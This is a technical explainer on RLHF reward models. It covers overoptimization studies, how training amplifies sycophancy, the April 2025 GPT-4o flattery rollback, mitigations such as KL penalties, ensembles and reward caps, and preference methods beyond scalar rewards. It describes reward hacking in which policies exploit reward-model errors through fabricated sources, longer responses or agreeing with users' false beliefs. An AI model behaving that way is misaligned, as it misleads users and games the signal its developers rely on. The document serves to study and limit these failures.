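A short training trial can't rule out a later decline in the true reward. Razin and colleagues saw cases in which training on a reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but only for the first few passes over the data. After that, the true reward levelled off and could fall.

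### What an acceptance test would contain

A developer can sensibly accept a reward model only for a particular policy, set of prompts and optimization method. For best-of-$n$, a short test can be enough. The developer measures the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses, then runs the selection at the planned $n$ and has people compare the winners with ordinary responses. The comparison is necessary because a rare flaw in the reward model barely affects its accuracy.

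For reinforcement learning, the developer could draw ten responses to each of 500 training prompts. The 5,000 scores give the spread within each prompt and the averages that harm-aware accuracy needs. People who did not label the training data then compare two responses per prompt, and experts check some of their choices for shared biases. These comparisons supply the accuracy figures and the calibration table. A smaller set of prompts with closed triples allows the transitivity tests. The developer should fix the grounds for rejection before seeing any results:

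| Check | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | Always picking the longer response predicts people's choices equally well |
| Calibration | The largest gaps remain far too large after rescaling |
| Edited responses | A harmless edit moves the score more than a real error does |
| Spread | On many prompts, the policy's responses get almost the same score even though people clearly prefer some of them |
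| Two or more trial runs | In any run, people prefer the starting policy, or responses grow much longer without getting better |

Benchmark scores can help a developer choose which reward models to test, but the evidence doesn't justify accepting one based on those scores. A developer who changes the starting policy or the prompts has to repeat the test, because the reward model's accuracy, the spread of its scores and the effect of each error depend on both.

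## Overoptimization in practice and ways to limit it

Tests run before training describe only the initial policy. During training, the learned reward nearly always rises, but the true reward may at some point level off and then fall. Finding that point takes many measurements of the true reward, which would be very expensive with human judges, so researchers usually use a second, larger reward model instead.

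### Measuring the true reward with a gold model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the foundational study of overoptimization, carried out at OpenAI. The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model, whose score they treated as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held out 10% of these comparisons and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using both best-of-$n$ and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), and recorded the gold score throughout.

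One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 sampled answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score changes erratically with the number of samples for a single prompt, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

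Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but here $\beta$ is the KL weight.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$, with height $\alpha^2/(4\gamma)$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$, with height $\gamma d$.

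The table uses made-up coefficients chosen for convenience, with $\gamma = 0.2$ for both methods, $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-$n$, and $\alpha = 0.6$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | Below 0 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 225 | Below 0 | 0.88 |
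| 400 | Below 0 | About 0 |

For best-of-$n$, a KL divergence of 6.25 corresponds to about 1,400 draws, 10 to about 60,000, and 25 to about 200 billion. With these coefficients, a developer would run out of computing power long before best-of-$n$ lost all of its gain.

In the real measurements too, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore be past the peak gold score for best-of-$n$ but short of it for reinforcement learning. The two methods look much more alike when optimization is measured by the learned reward instead of KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

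Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to 1,000 draws, and the curve then accurately predicted the gold score at up to 60,000 draws. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward.

They attribute part of the shortfall to selection of random errors, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Such errors reduce the gain but never make the true reward fall, so the fall must have another cause. They think the main cause is that the policy moves to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

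### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the peak came later and was higher. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward model size, and only $\gamma$ fell as the models grew. The distance to the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\gamma$, so a small reduction in $\gamma$ moves the peak much further out. In the example, reducing $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 16 to 55 and raises its height from 1.0 to 1.5.

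More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, while training once on 8,000 different ones gave substantially better results.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

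The experiment probably understates how severe overoptimization is with real annotators. The gold model and the proxy models trained on its labels all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes that people would not make. The gold labels also contained no noise. The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that the experiment can't capture the difference between human labels and what people actually want, because the gold model defines the truth.

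### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, but it still has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference policy. DPO does not optimize the policy against a fixed reward network, so one might hope that overoptimization would disappear.

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO can also overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven KL weights each. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Most runs with weak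 KL constraints reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately. IPO overoptimized least, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. SLiC stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a set margin, whereas IPO also narrows the gap if it exceeds the target. SLiC overoptimized about as much as DPO, which suggests that it isn't enough for a loss to stop widening the gap.

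The reinforcement learning curve from the gold-model experiment also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the study confirms that win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, but not that the curve has a logarithmic term.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy is uniform, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second responses, with one annotator preferring each. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between those two responses' probabilities. A policy that produces each of them half the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that produces each 0.5% of the time and the third response, which nobody judged, 99% of the time. Real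 datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move a lot of probability to text that no comparison supports.

### When optimization amplifies sycophancy

In the gold-model experiment, the labels were correct by definition because the model that supplied them also defined the true reward. Human labels may be biased toward sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. If they are, even a reward model that reproduces them perfectly can make the policy worse.

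In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose the reference policy agrees with it with probability $p$ and corrects it otherwise. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over corrections. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then agrees with probability

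$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement increases if and only if $m_1 > m_0$. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction. The optimal policy then agrees 54% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy never agrees, the optimal policy never does either, whatever the reward.

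The condition reduces to a comparison of average scores when the KL weight $\beta$ is large, but depends mostly on the highest scores when $\beta$ is small. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually tactful, score 2. Training increases agreement at $\beta = 1$ but reduces it at $\beta = 0.2$, because the tactful corrections then outweigh all other responses. The reverse can also happen, so a developer can't infer the effect of strong optimization from average scores. The same argument applies to best-of-$n$, with a response's rank among the policy's responses, raised to the power $n-1$, in place of the exponential.

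If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the difference in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing response. The learned reward is therefore higher on average for agreement only if these log-odds average above zero, which isn't guaranteed even when people choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose three quarters of agreeing responses beat any correction 70% of the time, and the remaining quarter are so absurd that they win only 5% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.1, so the learned reward is slightly higher on average for corrections.

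When the reward model is misspecified, even the average log-odds can differ in sign from the fitted reward gap. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses for which the average is 0.32 in favour of agreement, while the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. This happens because one pair with a very strong preference affects the average much more than the fit. They prove that the signs match if the average is large compared with the model's errors. For example, if all choice probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the fitted ones are off by 0.02 on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 guarantees a match.

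One experiment measured how often reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored them. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the largest reward model did no better than the others.

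The researchers then ran best-of-$n$ with a different language model. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, sycophancy rose with $n$, and on the others it fell. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. These results fit the theory, but the instructions to agree probably also made responses more encouraging in tone. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured preference may be for style.

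### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on sycophancy*, said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. According to the post, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

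That account resembles the theory. Adding a reward that favours agreement to one that favours correction can make the total favour agreement, even if the new signal is useful on other prompts. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes the prompt judges the answer, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that share it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who write the prompts. But OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the new signal from the other changes, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

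According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations did not detect the problem, and some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because A/B tests with users gave favourable results. Those tests counted thumbs ratings among their measures, so a policy trained to earn thumbs-up would do well on them whether or not its answers were better.

### KL penalties and early stopping

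The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but Gao and colleagues found that it raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. The researchers ran most of their experiments without a penalty, and they caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each step, and for reasons they could not explain, that limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

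Early stopping still prevents a lot of damage. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a penalty nearly halved the true reward, while the best KL weight raised it slightly. With either method, the developer must measure the true reward to choose the KL weight $\beta$ or decide when to stop. Neither the KL weight nor a KL limit protects against the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

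The fitted curve suggests that a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should stop early. At $x$ times the peak distance, a reinforcement learning run keeps a share $x(1-\log x)$ of its maximum gain, whatever the coefficients are. It keeps 85% at half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak, but only 61% at twice the peak distance and nothing at 2.7 times.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

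An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. Averaging their scores reduces errors that differ between them. If each of $k$ models has errors with variance $s^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $c$, the average has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

In the earlier Gaussian example, the true reward and the error had equal variance, and half of the gain in learned reward was real. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that share to 83%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share is only 63%, and adding more models can't raise it above 67%.

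A pessimistic score subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the ensemble's average, or takes the lowest score in the ensemble. Suppose four of five reward models score an answer with a fabricated source at 1.1, and the fifth scores it at 0. The average is 0.88, so this answer beats an honest one that all five models score at 0.85. If the lowest score is used instead, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.

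An ensemble of reward models fails when every model makes the same mistake, which is likely if they all learned from the same biased comparisons. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Lowering the reward when the models disagree also penalizes good answers that are merely unusual, because the models disagree about those too.

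### Bounded and reshaped rewards

A developer can also cap the learned reward. In the earlier example of fabricated sources, suppose the flawed responses score 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, a cap of 1 cuts their share of the optimal policy's responses from 99.5% to about 1%, because they no longer outscore the best honest ones.

A cap works well here because the flawed scores lie above the ordinary range of 0 to 1. If the flawed scores were 0.99, the cap would change nothing. A cap also removes any incentive to improve responses that already reach it, and developers have to choose its level without knowing which high scores are mistakes. It helps even less with best-of-$n$, because it can create ties but never reverse the order of two responses. The result by Oko and colleagues that assumes clipped rewards is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't measure how well caps work in training.

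Other methods subtract a penalty for a known bias, usually length. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, evidently because other exploits remained. At low KL divergence, the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient penalty. Subtracting

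$$\lambda = \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the reward of every agreeing response, whenever this number is positive, keeps agreement at the reference policy's rate. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the policy goes on agreeing 30% of the time. Among all policies that do not increase agreement, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum.

They have not tested this penalty in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling. The penalty requires a program that can detect agreement with a false belief. Implied agreement is hard to detect, so the policy may learn to flatter in ways the program misses. The penalty also does not reduce any sycophancy already in the reference policy.

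### Fresh comparisons on the current policy

New comparisons are most useful when they include the responses the policy uses to exploit the reward model. In the fabricated-sources example, 1,000 comparisons between random responses from the reference policy contain about two in which exactly one response is flawed. If the developer instead compares best-of-1,000 winners with ordinary responses, about 630 of 1,000 comparisons involve a flawed winner. A reward model trained on those comparisons should quickly learn to penalize fabricated sources, if the annotators check the sources.

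Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their fitted curve. Suppose a developer divides training into $k$ rounds, each covering a distance $d/k$, and trains a new reward model before each round. If the coefficients stay constant and distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k\,R_{\text{RL}}(d/k) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\log d) + \gamma\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the gain from the fresh data. Taken literally, the formula implies that a thousand rounds can reach a peak a thousand times as high as one round. That can't be right, because later rounds start from a better policy with less room for improvement. Gao and colleagues say the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they did not test it.

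New comparisons don't correct a bias that the annotators share. If annotators prefer agreement in the first round, they will probably still prefer it in later rounds, and each new reward model will learn the same preference from more persuasive examples. The developer has to change who judges the responses or what the judges can see to correct a flattering policy.

### Repairing a reward instead of relearning it

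When a reward is mostly right, a correction may take less feedback than a new reward model. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a reward function written by hand and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, their method:

1. trains a policy on the current reward;
2. collects human preferences between that policy's behaviour and the behaviour of a trusted reference policy;
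3. fits the correction to all the preferences so far.

The fitting loss discourages corrections where the original reward ranked a pair correctly. Where it ranked a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising the reward of the better one. This suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, such as the average-speed reward in the earlier traffic example. The pressure to keep corrections small weakens over the rounds, in case the original reward has other faults.

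On a set of control tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer preferences. However, the preferences came from a simulated judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the tasks did not involve language. A developer could in principle learn a correction for an existing flawed reward model in the same way, but it is not yet known whether this works for language models. The correction can fix only faults that appear in the compared behaviour and that the judge notices.

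### Reward models that change during training

Retraining a large reward model after every few policy updates takes a lot of compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that needs less. Its reward model takes as input both the text and the policy's hidden states (the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response). After each training step, R2M updates only the final scoring layer and the part that combines these two inputs. It treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new comparison, so it needs no new human labels. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within each group of responses, because they tend to bunch together late in training.

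The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model to judge answers and corrects for their length.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| Updates to the scoring layer only | 31.0% |
| R2M, with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

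The comparison with noise suggests that the hidden states contribute useful information. The updated reward model also ranked 78.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, up from 72.3% for the original, with little extra computation. The policy moved further from the reference policy than one trained with a fixed reward model, and its answers were shorter, though still longer than the starting policy's.

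These results are promising, but they don't show that R2M prevents overoptimization. The main experiments include no curve of true reward during training, so true reward could still have peaked and then fallen if training had continued a little longer. R2M also gave higher rewards throughout, and larger score differences have much the same effect as a smaller KL weight, so part of the gain may come from stronger optimization. The clearest weakness is that the labels depend on the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives its top score to an answer with a fabricated source, the new comparison marks that answer as preferred, and the update reinforces the mistake.

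### Signs that the peak has passed

The learned reward rises both before and after output quality peaks, so a developer needs other evidence from saved checkpoints (copies of the policy from different points in training) to locate the peak.

| Sign | How much it reveals about the peak |
|---|---|
| The learned reward is still rising | Almost nothing |
| People who did not label the training data prefer an earlier checkpoint | Strong evidence that the peak has passed |
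| A reward model trained on other data gives falling scores | Good evidence, unless both models share a bias |
| Responses get longer without winning more comparisons | A warning of a common exploit |
| The policy agrees more often with false claims on a fixed set of prompts | Strong evidence of growing sycophancy, even if users are happier |
| The KL divergence exceeds the value at which similar runs peaked | A reason to run more comparisons |

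For DPO and related methods, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between win rate and either training loss or implicit reward accuracy among models of the same size. These statistics are therefore no substitute for measuring the win rate. In their experiments, the probability of the preferred responses fell both while the policy was improving and after its performance peaked, so a fall alone is not a reason to stop training.

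Developers need enough human comparisons between checkpoints to detect a modest decline. If people choose the later checkpoint 45% of the time, it takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. The first checkpoints should also come early. In most of the loosely constrained runs in the DPO experiments, the best policy appeared before training was a quarter complete, so a developer who evaluated only the finished model would have missed it.

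## Training on preferences without a single scalar reward

Penalties, ensembles and early stopping limit how much a policy can exploit an inaccurate reward score, but they keep the scalar assumption. Several other methods drop part of that assumption. Their advocates criticize reward models for different reasons.

| Method | What it drops | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | The separate reward network | Bradley-Terry, with one reward per response |
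| IPO | The log-odds scale | One number per response: its average win rate |
| Nash learning | Any fixed score for a response | Choice probabilities for pairs |
| Vector models | The single number | A separate evaluation of each response |
| Several scores, distributions, rubrics | The single number during evaluation | Usually one number during training |

### A policy that contains its own reward model

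Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward network and the reinforcement learning step but keeps the whole Bradley-Terry model, as a short substitution proves. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

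The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that DPO, with almost no tuning, performed as well as or better than PPO-based training.

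If 88% of people choose $y_1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy multiplies the reference odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by about 55. Fitting a reward model to the same choices and then solving the KL-penalized problem exactly gives the same factor. If the policy is flexible enough and every pair is compared equally often, DPO therefore also ranks responses by Borda score, and adding a near-copy of a response can still change which response wins.

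The two methods differ in practice because DPO usually learns from a fixed dataset. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a theorem that methods that learn from a fixed dataset need data covering the responses of every policy that training might reach. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples only needs data covering the best policy's responses.

### Average win rates with bounded gaps

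Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who objected that near-certain preferences overwhelm the KL penalty, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It uses the choice probability itself instead of its log-odds. Let $\mu$ be a fixed policy that supplies opponents, and let $W(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. IPO maximizes the policy's average $W$ minus the KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues give the solution and a loss that reaches it without reinforcement learning:

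$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{W(y)/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Here $h$ is the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. (Raheja and Pochhi write the target as $1/\beta$, which only changes the meaning of $\beta$ by a factor of two.)

Suppose a share $q$ of annotators choose the first of two responses. With $h$ measured for the first response, the average loss is $q(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2 + (1-q)(h+\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. This is lowest at $h = (q-\tfrac12)/\beta$, which is finite even when the annotators are unanimous.

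| Share choosing the first response | Odds factor, Bradley-Terry, β = 0.1 | Odds factor, IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 90% | about 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | about $10^{20}$ | 134 |
| 100% | Infinite | 148 |

The two columns use the same $\beta$, but a developer would normally choose a smaller one for IPO because its rewards lie between 0 and 1. A bounded target can also be too small. If the reference policy writes the rejected response 1,000 times as often as the chosen one, increasing the chosen response's relative likelihood by a factor of 148 still leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the general point that the margin must be large enough to overcome the reference policy's bias on every pair. The bound also applies only to the ratio between two responses, and *Preference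 as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both can move far from the reference policy together.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) claims that IPO can model non-transitive preferences. IPO can train on them, since $W$ exists whether or not the preferences form a cycle. But $W$ is one number per response, so *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary KL-penalized training with a different reward. If all responses are equally likely under $\mu$, these rewards rank responses by Borda score. In the earlier example, this ranking still puts the cautious answer ahead of the direct one, even though 60% of people prefer the direct one.

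IPO's result also depends on which opponents the responses are compared against. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the choice probabilities, the sampling strategy and the reference policy. For example, suppose three responses called rock, paper and scissors beat each other as in the game, but only 90% of the time. If $\mu$ produces rock half the time and the others a quarter each, $W$ is 0.6 for paper, 0.5 for rock and 0.4 for scissors. If $\mu$ instead produces paper half the time and the others a quarter each, scissors has the highest $W$.

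### A game between two policies

Nash learning removes this dependence by letting the opponent adapt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) starts with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that people choose the first. Two policies then play a game in which each writes a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

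$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y,y')\big].$$

For a finite set of responses, some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, even when preferences form cycles. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which states that the highest win rate one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the opponent can hold that player. Both players have the same options, so this value must be one half. If both players use this policy, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the equilibrium is unique when both players are subject to a KL penalty.

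If one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always produces that response. It therefore produces the direct answer rather than the cautious one, and adding the copy with a typo doesn't change this. But a 51% majority would have the same effect as a 99% one, so Nash learning doesn't by itself protect minorities. In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, its advantage is that it has the lowest possible worst-case loss of average utility.

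In the rock-paper-scissors example with 90% win rates, every response wins half its comparisons overall. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. The equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

Now suppose rock beats scissors 95% of the time instead of 90%. The equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. That distance is 40 percentage points for rock and scissors and 45 for paper.

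| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | 0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Policy trained on that reward, β = 0.1 | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| Equilibrium without a penalty | 32% | 36% | 32% |

The scalar fit favors rock because rock won more comparisons. The equilibrium shifts towards paper because scissors, which beats paper, has become weaker. The reward-trained policy starts from a uniform reference policy, and an opponent that always writes paper beats it 67% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the reward-trained policy would write only rock and lose to paper 90% of the time.

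### The price of playing the game

A reward model scores 100 responses in 100 evaluations, but a preference model needs 4,950 to compare every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a preference model's prediction can also change when the two responses swap places, even if the developer shuffled their order during training. Averaging the predictions from both orders would double the number of evaluations to 9,900.

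Training is also less stable. The usual algorithm raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy. When preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a policy that mostly plays rock moves towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the average of all these policies approaches the equilibrium while the latest one keeps circling it. To use the average, a developer would have to store the past models and pick one at random for each answer.

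A KL penalty can stop the circling, but it moves the equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy writes rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalized equilibrium writes rock 42% of the time, paper 43% and scissors 16%, and an opponent that always writes paper beats it 60% of the time. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* repeatedly replaces the reference policy in the penalty with the latest equilibrium, which leads to the equilibrium of the original game. However, this also lets the policy move far from the original reference policy, where the errors of the preference model, which is also a learned proxy, can get larger.

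A simpler option is to run IPO with the current policy as the opponent. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a basic self-play method is equivalent to this online version of IPO. The paper proves that the method converges but finds a possible limit to its stability, and adds a term that makes each update smaller.

Random answers are another drawback. Choosing randomly among three jokes may be harmless, but a user who asks the same medical question twice may object to conflicting advice. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) also question the goal, because planning for the worst opponent may be more pessimistic than fine-tuning requires. Chatbot users, for example, don't study the model's policy and then choose a rival response.

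### A vector for each response

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues avoids the quadratic cost. The network evaluates each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector instead of one number. With two coordinates, $(a_i, b_i)$ for response $i$, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

If the second coordinate of every vector is 1, the log-odds become $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. In general, each vector can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The log-odds equal the product of the two lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from $i$ to $j$, so a response beats any other whose arrow is less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from its own. Three arrows of length 1.59, spaced 120 degrees apart, produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each response beats the next 90% of the time. With enough coordinates,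 the model can reproduce any table of pairwise log-odds.

Vectors can also fit failures of Bradley-Terry that involve no cycle. Two coordinates are enough for any three responses, including the two essays and the copy with a typo. The second essay's arrow points in the same direction as the first essay's but is only about 1% as long. (The published implementation gives every arrow the same length to stabilize training, which rules out this solution in two dimensions.)

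Two coordinates can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. Such a response would need the other arrows to lie within a single half-turn, and arrows within one half-turn can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more coordinates help but that, for any fixed number, some cycle still leaves no room for a dominant response. Their hybrid model therefore adds a scalar:

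$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + \text{cyclic part}(i,j).$$

The scalar can rank a correct answer above three wrong ones, while the vectors describe a cycle among the wrong ones. The scalar and cyclic parts are fully separate only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model with vectors of length 1, the average was about $(0.13, -0.51)$, and the researchers acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some of the ordinary ranking.

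### Cycles or added capacity?

Both teams trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and measured accuracy on public benchmarks. The table gives the best result for each type of model, in per cent.

| Benchmark and base model | Study | Bradley-Terry | Vector | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
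| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

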